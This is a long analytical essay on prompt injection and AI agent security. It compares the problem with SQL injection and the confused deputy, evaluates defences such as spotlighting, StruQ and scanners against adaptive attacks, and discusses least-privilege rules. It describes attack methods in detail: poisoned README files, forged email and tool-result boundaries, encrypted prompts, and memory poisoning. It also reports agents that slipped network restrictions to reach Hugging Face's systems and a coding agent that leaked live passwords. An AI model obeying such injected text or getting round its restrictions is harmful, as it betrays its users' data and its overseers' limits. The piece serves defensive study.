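The limits reduce an agent's usefulness more, though. A disconnected computer can still display a document. Lawrence gives the example of asking an agent to book a restaurant, order flowers and email a calendar reminder to the user's wife. An agent without access to the user's accounts would be safe from most attacks, but it could do none of these tasks.

AutoRun was a separate feature, so Microsoft could disable it and people could still read their files. A language model has no equivalent feature to disable, because the same process that interprets a page also lets the page influence what the model does next.

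Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* describes an older episode that fits this problem better. Any program on Windows 95 could do anything to any data on the computer, and thousands of legitimate programs depended on that freedom. Antivirus companies could only block one trick at a time. When they started checking whether program files had grown longer, the Chernobyl virus hid its code in unused space inside the files. Microsoft eventually moved its users to a different operating system, Windows NT, but this took until Windows XP became common in the 2000s. Engineers in 1995 at least knew how to design a secure operating system, but the post argues that, when it was written, nobody knew how to do the same for AI, even in principle.

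That is a serious objection to the claim that agents need only a better default. But it concerns only the model, and a developer can still stop the harness from automatically carrying out every request the model writes. In that sense an agent does have an AutoRun setting. Turning it off inconveniences more people than Microsoft's change did, since few people missed AutoRun and many want an agent to work without interruption. Second Thoughts acknowledges designs that restrict agents from outside, but finds that they either seriously limit what an agent can do or make attacks harder without ruling them out.

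Unlike a USB stick, an AI model can sometimes notice that the content it carries looks suspicious, and newer models are better at this. OpenAI reports that most of the attacks it knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. It also expects that a maximally intelligent model would resist social engineering better than a person, but says that using such a model will not always be feasible or affordable.

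*AI agents cannot be trusted* replies that harder does not mean impossible. This reply is weak on its own, because every lock only makes burglary harder, but it is stronger when attempts take little effort. If a model obeyed one hostile message in a thousand, and each attempt were independent, an attacker who sent a thousand messages would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. That risk may be acceptable if the agent can only waste someone's time, but not if it can empty an account. Better resistance lets an operator grant more access for the same expected loss, but the operator still has to consider what happens when resistance fails.

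The capacity that lets a model refuse instructions also lets it improvise. Unlike a USB stick, an agent can look for another way in after its first attempt fails, as OpenAI's agents did when they got around network restrictions and into Hugging Face's systems.

**Agents also go wrong when nobody is attacking them.** *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it gathered the computer's stored variables and leaked live passwords. It had been reading entire configuration files over ten sessions. An argument about the danger of strangers does not cover this case, but limits on access do, because an assistant cannot leak passwords it cannot read. The USB comparison covers such errors only if we treat the agent itself as the stick and stop assuming that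 the danger comes from outside.

### Other ways to describe the problem

Security specialists more often use other comparisons, and the choice affects which controls they think of.

Prompt injection takes its name from SQL injection, which worked because many websites built database commands by pasting in whatever a visitor typed. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) groups both attacks with an old weakness of the telephone network, which once carried its control signals on the same line as people's voices, so a caller could whistle a command. Telephone companies fixed this by sending commands on a separate channel. The remedy for SQL injection, the parameterised query, also separates commands from data. The developer writes the command in advance and leaves gaps, and the database treats whatever fills them as data.

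In December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that comparing the two is dangerous. He points out that a database processes commands and data differently, whereas a language model only predicts the next token, a small piece of text. Developers can train a model to favour some text over other text, or mark which passages are data, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between commands and data. He worries that engineers who remember SQL injection will expect a complete fix and build as though one were coming. He does accept one lesson from SQL injection. Attacks peaked around 2010, after websites everywhere had come to depend on databases and few had protected them, and he fears that companies are now adding AI to most of their applications in the same way.

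David C seems right about the remedy. The comparison still explains the cause well, provided nobody infers from it that a parameterised prompt exists.

**The confused deputy.** David C prefers this description, which comes from a mishap at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Norm Hardy tells the story in *The Confused Deputy*. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company gave it permission to write files there. The billing records were in the same directory. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

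The customer had no right to touch that file, but the compiler ran exactly as programmed. Hardy argues that this happened because the compiler held authority from two sources, the customer and the company, and had no way to express which one it was using. MITRE's *Unintended Proxy or Intermediary ('Confused Deputy')*, an entry in a catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the problem as a program losing track of where a request came from and passing it on as its own.

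Tymshare first gave the compiler a way to switch between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable tokens that each identify a file and grant permission to use it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. The customer would have no capability for the billing file, and so could not pass one to the compiler.

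A mail assistant is in the compiler's position when it uses its owner's permissions to do what a sender asked. An engineer could rewrite the compiler to keep the two authorities apart, but a language model takes in the owner's words and the sender's words as one stream, so David C calls it "inherently confusable". He concludes that designers should rely on fixed rules outside the model to limit what a confused model can do. If a system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk, he suggests that the system may not be a good use for a language model.

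OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds and gift cards. Customers will lie to this worker, and some will make threats. A sensible company trains its staff and also uses software to cap each customer's refunds and flag likely phishing emails. OpenAI recommends asking what controls a human in the same job would have, and building those for the agent.

The comparison with an employee who can be swindled is easy for a manager to apply, and it allows for deception that contains no recognisable attack. But it can mislead about scale. A swindler whose story works on one employee has to try it again on the next. Thousands of agents may run on the same model, so a message that works on one has a good chance of working on many others.

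In *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), published by the British defence and security think tank RUSI, Paul Martin and Sarah Mercer define an insider as a person who betrays trust by exploiting legitimate access for unauthorised purposes. They say the definition still works with "entity" in place of "person". They divide the controls into those applied before trusting someone, such as vetting, and those applied afterwards, such as continuous monitoring. In *AI Agents Have Become an Insider-Risk Problem* (2026), Schuett applies the idea to the Hugging Face intrusion, arguing that agents can work with legitimate credentials and improvise.

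Monitoring is a useful addition because the other descriptions cover preventing bad actions more than detecting them. But Martin and Mercer concede that much of personnel security has little solid evidence to support it, and that early signs of trouble are even harder to recognise in an AI than in a person. Vetting also transfers badly to AI agents. It may reveal something about a model's own tendencies, but an agent that passes every check can still be misled by a hostile email it reads later.

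*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares a model to a program that the operating system does not trust. This comparison best covers attackers, errors and bad training together.

The paper acknowledges that the likeness has limits. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for, so they can list its permissions once and the user can approve them at installation. An agent's task changes with every conversation, and often while it is working, so somebody has to keep deciding what it should be able to access. Web browsers face a related problem when a page loads new code, and they handle it by checking which site the code came from and restricting what it can access. It is hard to establish where an instruction to an agent came from, and training a model to give outside instructions less weight does not reliably limit what those instructions can make it do.

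### When the agent has to follow a manual

A developer who asks an agent to install software wants it to follow the steps in the README, a text file that accompanies a project. A stranger usually wrote those steps, but most advice on prompt injection assumes that an agent should ignore instructions from strangers.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when one of those steps is hostile. They took 500 real README files and added instructions to send a private file elsewhere. Some were direct commands, while others were worded as a security tip about making backups, a request to sync a file with the team, or a reference to company policy. They also placed some instructions in linked documents, up to five links away from the README. A commercial agent with control of a computer sent out the private data in up to 85% of attempts, and the results were similar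 across five programming languages and three positions in the file.

None of the 15 people in a user study detected the instructions planted in the files, and none of 18 automated defences was reliable without raising too many false alarms. With so few people in the study, the true detection rate could still be nearly one in five, but even that would make human review a weak defence.

The lesson of SQL injection, never to run data as a command, does not help here because an agent that followed it could not install anything. Vetting and training the agent against disloyalty would not help much either, because even a perfectly loyal agent would still follow the manual. Monitoring might catch a private file being sent out, but installing software normally involves downloads, scripts and new connections, so an odd one is harder to notice. A company that thinks in terms of customer service might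 have the agent ask before an unusual step, but the user study suggests the person it asks may well approve.

The confused deputy and the untrusted process lead to a better answer, which is to let the agent follow the manual with only the authority that the manual's author ought to have. The installation can write to the project's folder and download packages, but it doesn't need the developer's private files, so the agent should not be able to read them while it works. Comparing the manual to a USB stick leads to the same precaution, because a cautious office would open the stick on a separate computer with nothing valuable on it. In both cases, the risk returns when someone moves the result to an important computer. Someone also still has to decide what the installation needs, which is difficult when the manual itself is the best available description.

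### When the agent believes something false

An attacker may not need to give the agent any instructions. If the attacker supplies false information instead, the agent keeps to the user's task but uses that information to carry it out. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) therefore lists malicious data separately from malicious instructions.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies forgeries of the information that agents rely on most. When a mail tool returns a message, it puts the sender's address and the text in separate fields, divided by punctuation. The mail system supplies the address, so the agent has reason to trust it. The researchers wrote a message whose text imitated that punctuation and then appeared to begin a second email, from someone the user knew. The mail tool handled all of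 this as the text of one message, but the model interpreted it as two messages.

They used the same method on commercial agents. In one attack on a coding agent, a proposed change to a project included a forged tool result. The agent treated the result as real and accepted the change without reviewing the actual code. In another, a fake element on a web page made a browsing agent click where the attacker wanted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the reports.

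Injected instructions succeeded at most 0.7% of the time against the best agent defences the team tested, while forged data succeeded up to 50% of the time. The 50% is a maximum, not an average, but the gap is large enough to show that a defence that stops almost all injected instructions can still be poor at stopping forged data.

SQL injection is again a bad guide to prompt injection, for two reasons. First, an attacker on a database has to reproduce its punctuation exactly, so a program can make the input harmless by putting a special character in front of each quotation mark. But Choi and colleagues found that language models often treated the altered marks as real boundaries. Second, even perfect separation of instructions from data would leave false statements in the data, just as a parameterised query will store a wrong bank account number.

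The idea of a confused deputy helps with forged origins, where an attacker poses as a colleague and the program misidentifies the sender. If the mail system checks the sender, outside the model, the forgery gains the attacker nothing. The idea doesn't help when a thief takes over a supplier's email account and sends new bank details for an invoice that the user has asked the agent to pay. The sender's address is real, the user authorised the payment, and the agent has not confused anyone's authority. An operating system would also let the request through, unless someone had written a rule about which accounts may receive money. A monitor designed to detect a disloyal insider would register only a routine bill payment.

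AutoRun doesn't resemble this case either, since nothing on the stick has to run. A nearer USB equivalent is an ordinary document containing a false invoice, which neither a scanner nor a disconnected computer would stop. The customer-service comparison is the most useful here, because companies have always had employees who handle money and hear lies, and their controls do not depend on spotting the liar. An accounts clerk who receives new bank details calls the supplier on a number already on file, and needs a second signature for payments above a certain sum. An agent's operator can require the same two checks for payments the agent handles.

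## Training models and scanning content to resist injected instructions

Payment checks are there in case a lie gets through to the agent. Developers also try to make the agent harder to fool by training the model to ignore instructions in the text it retrieves and by scanning that text before the model reads it. Both methods stop most of the attacks they were designed for, but attackers who study the defence first have often got past them.

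### No built-in line between instructions and data

A parameterised database query is safe because the database settles what the command is before it looks at what a visitor typed.

Computer memory has a similar safeguard. A program's code and data sit in the same memory, and attackers used to exploit this by sending a program more data than it had room for. The excess spilled into neighbouring memory, and the processor could run it as code. Modern processors let the operating system mark the areas that hold data as non-executable, and they do not run anything stored there. David C gives a related example, the Memory Tagging Extension in Arm processors, which labels areas of memory and enforces the labels.

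The database and the processor each apply a fixed rule to all data, whether it is a surname or cleverly written malicious code, so neither safeguard depends on judging what the attacker sent.

A language model has no mechanism for enforcing such a rule, because it performs the same calculation on every token in its context window, whether the token comes from the operator's instructions or a stranger's email. A marker showing where the email begins affects the output only to the extent that the model has learned in training to respond to it. David C therefore thinks there is a good chance that prompt injection will never be fixed as completely as SQL injection has been.

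### Marking text and ranking its sources

The simplest of these methods is to mark the untrusted text. Researchers at Microsoft described a version called spotlighting in 2024. In the basic form, the harness puts a special mark before and after each piece of outside text, and the operator instructs the model not to follow orders between the marks. An attacker who guesses the closing mark can write it into a message so that the untrusted text appears to end early. A stronger form therefore inserts a special character between all the words of the outside text, so that every part is marked. In the strongest form, the harness encodes the outside text, for instance in Base64, which turns it into apparently random letters and digits. The text then looks nothing like the operator's instructions, but the model has to decode it, and weaker models make mistakes in doing so.

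Prompt sandwiching is a cruder method in which the harness repeats the user's request after the outside text, so that the last instruction the model reads is the user's.

Marks and reminders work only if the model acts on them, so developers also train models to rank instructions by source. The instruction hierarchy, a scheme OpenAI researchers published in 2024, puts the operator's instructions first, then the user's, and text returned by tools last. To teach the ranking, developers build examples in which a lower-ranked text contradicts a higher-ranked one. For instance, a web page the model has to summarise might contain an order to recommend a product, and training rewards the summary the model would have written without that order. Other examples contain harmless requests that the model should follow, such as a user asking for a reply in French, because a model that ignored everyone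 except the operator would be of little use.

StruQ, an academic method whose name is short for "structured queries", most closely imitates a parameterised query. The harness puts the request and the data in separate sections divided by reserved markers, and deletes those markers from incoming data so that nobody can forge them. The developers then train the model to ignore instructions planted in the data section. The harness deletes markers by a fixed rule, like those in a database, but ignoring planted instructions is still a tendency the model learned from examples.

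This is a form of adversarial training, in which developers attack a model during training and teach it the right response. The source of the attacks matters a great deal. Many published methods use a fixed collection, and their designers hope that a model that learns to resist those attacks will also resist new ones.

### Scanning content before the agent reads it

A scanner is a separate program, often a small language model, that classifies incoming text as safe or unsafe. Developers usually train it on a mixture of ordinary text and known attacks. Adding a scanner requires no change to the agent's model, so a company can add one to an agent it bought from someone else.

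Even a good scanner raises mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents read a million documents, ten of them malicious, and the scanner catches 95% of malicious documents and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It will probably catch nine or ten of the malicious documents, but it will also flag about 10,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in a thousand is real. Spending two minutes on each alarm would take more than 330 hours. If the company blocked every flagged document automatically, its agents would lose about 10,000 legitimate ones, and there would still be a 40% chance that at least one malicious document got through.

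For half the alarms to be real, the scanner could flag only about one harmless document in 100,000. Its designers can make it less sensitive, but then it will miss more attacks. Without that change, about half its alarms would still be real if attacks were much more common, with 10,000 malicious documents in the million.

This arithmetic assumes that the scanner can recognise an attack. OpenAI, which calls this kind of scanning "AI firewalling", reports that such scanners do not usually catch fully developed attacks. The email about "restructuring materials" shows why. Whether it is fraud depends on whether the meeting it follows up on took place and whether the company has the compliance system it mentions. A scanner that examines only the email cannot check either of these.

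Attackers can also disguise injected instructions by encrypting them. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) describes an attack that Rony Utevsky of the company Adversa developed against Grok, Elon Musk's AI model. A web page carried encrypted instructions along with the means to decrypt them. Scanners typically do not decrypt the text they check, so they had nothing to flag. Grok decrypted the instructions while summarising the page, followed them, and sent the user's personal data to an address the attacker controlled. The strongest form of spotlighting requires a model that can decode text, and that ability also lets the model read an attacker's disguised instructions.

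Some detectors check how incoming text affects a model's behaviour instead of looking for suspicious wording. Data Sentinel gives a model the text and tells it to ignore the text and repeat a secret word. If the model fails to repeat the word, the text has probably redirected it. MELON runs the agent twice, first normally and then with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the retrieved text probably caused the call, because a summary would not require it.

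### What happened when attackers could adapt

Most of these methods seemed to work very well when their designers tested them, usually against a fixed list of known attacks or general-purpose attack software that took no account of the defence. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations suspected that these tests were too easy. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead assumed, as cryptographers do, that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

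They tested twelve published defences. Some of these were meant to stop prompt injection and others to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get forbidden material out of the model. Their attacks all repeat one cycle. The attacker proposes some candidate texts, scores how close each comes to the goal, and uses the best ones to produce the next batch. They ran this cycle in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal numbers to calculate which changes of wording should bring it closer to the attacker's goal. The team found these unreliable, because small changes in wording can have large and unpredictable effects.
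- In reinforcement learning, a second language model writes the attacks, receives a score for each, and adjusts its own weights to write better ones.
- Evolutionary search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model write variations on the most successful.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of them, took part in an online competition.

The table gives the main results for the automated attacks.

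| Defence | How it works | Success of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks text by origin | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| RPO | Adds specially optimised wording to the prompt, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to ignore instructions in a data section | Every case tested |
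| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 96% |
| Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Scan text for attacks | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Scans text for attacks | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text stops a model repeating a secret word | Every case tested |
| MELON | Compares the agent's tool calls across two runs | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

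A fixed set of attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. The originally reported success rates were near zero for most of the twelve defenses.

One attack got past sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, by presenting the malicious step as something the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request does not help because the agent treats the malicious step as part of it. Labelling the text as outside material probably doesn't help much either, since the user asked the agent to use outside material.

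Most attacks on StruQ and the other training methods imitated messages from the operator. StruQ's harness removes forged copies of the real markers, but the model also responded to ordinary sentences that sounded official. The attacks that got past the scanners often resembled routine company policy, and flagging such text would cause many more false alarms. MELON failed when attackers told the model to disregard the hostile text during a summary, so the model made the malicious tool call only in the real run.

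Human attackers outperformed evolutionary search in a selected set of scenarios where the team compared them. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers collectively succeeded every time. They produced 265 successful attacks against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching.

These percentages describe what an attacker can achieve after a long search, not the chance that any one message will work. They also come from different tests, so they do not show which defence is best. The software that attacked the scanners received the scanner's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing a company would not get. But the human attackers succeeded with limited information about the system, and an attacker can often practise in private by buying the same product as the victim.

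Nasr and colleagues still think scanners are worth having because they are easy to install and block some crude attacks. Most of the attacks Google found on the open web were crude. Their study shows that a near-zero success rate for a fixed list of attacks is not good evidence that a defence will hold.

### Results from 2026

Nasr and colleagues point out that adversarial training made image recognition systems meaningfully more robust only when developers kept generating new attacks against the model throughout training. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker for the company's language models, trained through self-play, in which an AI system improves by competing against itself or another model. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to find weaknesses so that it can fix them before a wider release. Generating new attacks avoids the main weakness of a fixed list, although the models still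 learn only from the kinds of attack that GPT-Red can produce.

The same announcement reports that OpenAI's latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, meaning they score so well that the tests can no longer show much difference between models.

Published attack success rates for the leading models have fallen a long way during 2026, but they depend heavily on what the agent is doing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a safety report released in February, gives separate results for different settings. According to VentureBeat, an attack on the model in a restricted coding environment failed in all 200 attempts, even without extra safeguards. When the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with extended reasoning on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. The chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6%, and safeguards lowered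 it only to 57.1%.

By April the results were much better. The security company Gray Swan, working with Britain's AI Security Institute, ran attacks in 19 scenarios. *Prompt Injection Robustness* reports that a single attempt succeeded 0.1% of the time against Claude Mythos Preview and about 18% of the time against Opus 4.6. The rate for Mythos Preview stayed near zero after 100 attempts. Anthropic reported in June that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on Gray Swan's test, but on coding and computer-use tests its scores fell between those of two older models, Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the generally available version of Mythos 5, had an attack success rate of 0.41% in coding tests with adaptive attacks and 200 attempts per scenario, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8, according to Digital Applied (2026).

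OpenAI's figures show that its models resist indirect injection less well than direct injection. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model scored 99.99% on direct injections in October but 97.13% on indirect ones, which means it failed 0.01% and 2.87% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in an earlier model. This is probably because a direct injection openly contradicts a higher-ranked instruction, whereas an indirect one appears in material the user has asked the agent to use. Agents spend much of their time reading such material, so the lower score matters more for them.

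*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, places its attacks inside long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. PromptArmor says it is the only known benchmark on which any attack has succeeded against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding weaknesses, but if the claim is right, the model's perfect record on other tests partly reflected how easy those tests were.

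Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an Auto Mode that replaces requests for the user's permission with an automatic safety check. Auto Mode became the default in mid-August. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Anthropic commissioned an outside firm to test its resistance to prompt injection. The firm ran 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the attacks succeeded. Johann Rehberger then designed an attack specifically for Auto Mode, which worked roughly 60 to 80% of the time in a small sample.

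Rehberger built a website that looked like an archive of notebook records and contained no instructions to do anything harmful, then waited for an ordinary request to summarise it. The site rejected the agent's usual way of loading a page, so the model chose another tool and ended up with a folder of files. The model declined to run an unknown program in the folder and wrote its own small script instead. But it ran the script inside that folder, where Rehberger had left a file that the script loaded by mistake in place of a standard component.

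Neither ranking instructions by source nor scanning the page for hostile instructions helps against an attack like this, because the page contains no hostile instructions. Attackers got around non-executable memory in a similar way. Instead of sending code, they sent addresses that made the program run fragments of its own code in a harmful order.

The firm's result and Rehberger's can both be correct. Zero successful attacks in 72 scenarios is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 4% for scenarios of that kind, and it is not evidence about kinds of attack the firm did not include.

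### Why the number of attempts matters

If each attempt at an attack independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per attempt, an attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. The result is about the same for 1,000 attempts with a 0.1% chance each. At the 2.87% failure rate reported for GPT-6 Sol, an attacker would have an even chance after 24 attempts.

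Real attempts are not independent, and the difference can be large. At Opus 4.6's rate of 17.8% per attempt, the chance of at least one success would have passed 78.6% by the eighth attempt if attempts were independent, but the measured figure was 78.6% after 200. Presumably attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others, where more attempts of the same sort achieved little. The formula therefore overstates the chances of an attacker who keeps repeating one idea, though it can understate them for one who learns from each failure.

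Any published attack success rate also needs to specify whether it counts scenarios or individual attempts. Suppose a test allows 200 attempts in each scenario and reports a success rate of 0.41%. If at least one attempt succeeded in 0.41% of scenarios, the model is very hard to attack. If 0.41% of individual attempts succeeded, and attempts are independent, 200 attempts per scenario would produce at least one success in more than half of the scenarios.

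### Could a model become robust enough?

Some people reasonably expect this progress to continue until a model can safely decide for itself what to do with a stranger's text. The rate on Gray Swan's test fell from about 18% to 0.1% between models released two months apart, which fits OpenAI's expectation that the most intelligent models will outdo people at this. Companies already trust people with valuable things without proof that they cannot be deceived, so a model that was harder to deceive than a bank clerk, for example, would be an improvement.

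David C recommends logging failed tool calls, because an attacker will probably need many attempts to refine an attack and the failures may give an early warning. But an attacker who practises on their own account leaves nothing in the victim's logs until they send the version that works, though the company that runs the model might notice.

The main objection is that an average describes typical attacks, while a persistent attacker looks for the best one. Tests of Claude Code gave an average of zero, and one researcher then found an attack that usually worked. Nasr and colleagues argue that no test can prove a defence robust, and that testers can only try as hard as possible to break it and fail. Cryptographers set a higher standard, defining security against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, including attackers whose methods nobody has thought of. Nobody knows how to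 show that a language model meets such a standard. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly warns that an absence of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability in other settings.

A low but nonzero failure rate can be good enough for some purposes. If a small firm received ten unsophisticated injections a year and each had a 0.1% chance of working, it could expect about one success in a century. If someone sent one such injection to each of ten million personal agents, about 10,000 would succeed. If an attacker spent weeks on one company, the 0.1% would be a poor guide to the risk because it would not apply to the attack they eventually chose to send.

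The objection is strongest when people propose using the model as a security boundary, because the attacker's text then influences the model's verdict. Better training makes a bad verdict less likely but doesn't remove that influence. A design that stays secure even if the model is fooled does not have this weakness.

The evidence so far supports using trained resistance and scanners to reduce the number of successful attacks, but gives little support for relying on them where a single success would be intolerable. Stronger evidence would come from tests in which skilled attackers who knew the defence in detail made many attempts in realistic settings and still failed. Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies test their systems in roughly this way. David C advises buyers to beware of sellers who claim to stop prompt injection and to look for ones who can explain how they reduce it.

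## Least privilege: limiting what a misled agent can do

Even a model that ignores nearly every hostile instruction may eventually follow one, and the harm then depends on what the agent has permission to do. Least privilege is an old computer security rule for setting those permissions.

Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in 1975 that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job", in a passage included in Levchenko's course slides, *Principles* (2017). They intended the rule for accidents as well as attacks. A program with few permissions does less damage when it goes wrong, and if someone misuses a permission, investigators only have to examine the programs that hold it.

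Least privilege limits what a mail assistant may do once it has logged in. This is separate from authentication, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* defines as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request. An assistant that logs in with the right password has authenticated itself, whether it then answers a customer or forwards the bank statements.

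Least privilege is also different from isolation. Saltzer and Schroeder describe complete isolation as dividing a system into compartments with no flow of information or control between them. A completely isolated assistant could not receive a customer's email. Real sandboxes leave some openings, and least privilege is a rule for deciding which ones. An agent in a sandbox still has too much access if the sandbox contains the company's banking password.

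Saltzer and Schroeder also use the term confinement for letting a borrowed program use data while preventing the program from releasing it. Most companies want something like this from an agent that reads mail, but it is harder to achieve than withholding the data.

### Permissions for a task that keeps changing

Least privilege is hard to apply to an agent because, unlike a phone app, it has no fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who asks a browser agent to comment on issue 7745 in GitLab, a site for managing software projects, to say that the team is working on it. The agent needs to open that issue's page and write in its comment box, but needs no other access to GitLab or the rest of the developer's browser session. Nobody could have specified these permissions in advance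 because they depend on what the developer asks for.

Suppose the developer then asks for a summary of the same issue. The agent no longer needs write access, but its context window contains the issue page, where strangers may have posted. Clearing the context before setting new permissions is secure, but the agent loses everything it has learned so far. If the agent keeps the context, the program that chooses the new permissions may have to interpret the developer's request alongside an attacker's text.

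Some products avoid the problem by permanently granting the agent every permission any task might require. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that when Johann Rehberger planted instructions in the memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, the app could contact any server at any time, even when the user's request didn't require it.

### Four working rules

Designers who cannot list the exact permissions for every task can still rule out dangerous combinations. The best-known rule, from *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025), is never to combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. EchoLeak relied on this trifecta.

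He worries most about people who assemble the combination themselves. A company that sells a finished product can close a leak once someone reports it, but it cannot protect a user who connects tools from several sources. A single tool can also provide the whole combination. The MCP server for GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could access private projects, read public issues that anyone can file, and publish proposed changes.

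Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on this. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, it says, an agent must have "no more than two of the following three properties within a session":

- [A] It can process untrustworthy inputs.
- [B] It can access sensitive systems or private data.
- [C] It can change state or communicate externally.

Changing state means altering something outside the conversation, such as a file or a bank balance. A session lasts until the agent starts again with a fresh context window. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent should not work autonomously. At a minimum, it needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

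Meta applies the rule to a mail assistant by removing one property at a time. Without [A], the assistant reads only messages from trustworthy senders, such as close friends. Without [B], it has no sensitive data, for instance because it runs in a test environment. Without [C], it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or after a person has checked the draft. An assistant without [B] cannot read the user's real inbox, so in practice the choice is between removing [A] and removing [C].

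Meta's rule takes its name from *The Rule Of 2* in Chromium, Google's browser project, which tells programmers not to combine all three of untrustworthy inputs, high privilege and an unsafe programming language, meaning one that allows memory errors. Those programmers can keep both the untrustworthy inputs and the high privilege if they rewrite the code in a safe language. Agent developers have no safe language model to substitute, so Meta's rule has to take away something the agent uses.

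David C of the National Cyber Security Centre endorses Willison and Bista's rule that an agent should keep only the privileges of the party whose text it processes. By the same logic, an agent with text from two outsiders in its context may do only what both of them are allowed to do, which will often be almost nothing.

For ChatGPT, OpenAI uses source-sink analysis, which looks for dangerous combinations of a source and a sink. A source is any way for an attacker to influence the system, such as a web page the agent reads. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as following a link or sending information to someone else. OpenAI allows such combinations but tries to ensure that nothing dangerous happens silently. Safe Url is designed to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the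 user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and tells the agent to find another way.

### Where the rules disagree

The trifecta covers only data theft. Willison (2025) acknowledges this in *Prompt injection* and welcomes Meta's rule because it also covers actions. An agent with no access to private data can still do harm if a stranger's text can make it delete files or publish something.

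But Willison soon found a version of the same gap in Meta's rule, whose diagram labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and changing state "safe". Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] includes every sensitive system, whether or not it holds private data, so an agent without [B] can change only things that do not matter to its user's security. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but someone now has to decide which systems are sensitive. An agent with a browser and no private data could still fill strangers' web forms with spam, which Meta lists among the threats that its rule does not address.

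Source-sink analysis would flag that agent because it reads outside text and can act on it. Neither this analysis nor the other rules would flag an agent that has private data and can send it out but reads nothing from outside, although such an agent can still make serious mistakes.

These rules are all poor at stopping an agent from giving bad advice. The apartment listing can mislead an assistant into recommending it even when the assistant has no private data and no tool except the search the user asked for. Meta considers false information in an agent's answer less consequential and excludes it from its rule.

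Meta's rule applies within a session, but an attack can last longer. Suppose an agent reads a hostile web page on Monday, in a session with no private data, and saves a note in its memory. On Tuesday, in a new session, it has access to the user's mail and permission to send, and it reads nothing from outside except its own note. Each session has only two of the rule's three properties, but together they have all three, which completes the attack.

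The rule would prevent this if the operator counted Monday's note as untrustworthy input on Tuesday. Meta's post does not say whether the note should count. A commentary on the post, also titled *Agents Rule of Two*, asks whether "change state" includes changes to the agent's internal state, and says this will be crucial for agents that keep persistent notes. Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT's memory suggests that internal state has to be included. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends isolating and reviewing anything an agent carries between tasks, so that it cannot silently redirect sensitive actions.

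The same problem arises when an agent's permissions change within a session. Meta allows an agent to browse the internet and then gain access to internal systems, provided it permanently loses the ability to communicate at that moment. Any hostile text it read is still in the context window, but the agent can no longer send out what it finds. The reverse order would be unsafe, because an agent that had already read internal files could then visit a page that told it where to send them.

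The properties can be hard to separate. The same commentary points out that spam and private letters arrive in one inbox, so the assistant's private data and its untrusted content are partly the same messages. Restricting the assistant to messages from close friends helps only while no attacker takes over a friend's account or gets a friend to forward a malicious message.

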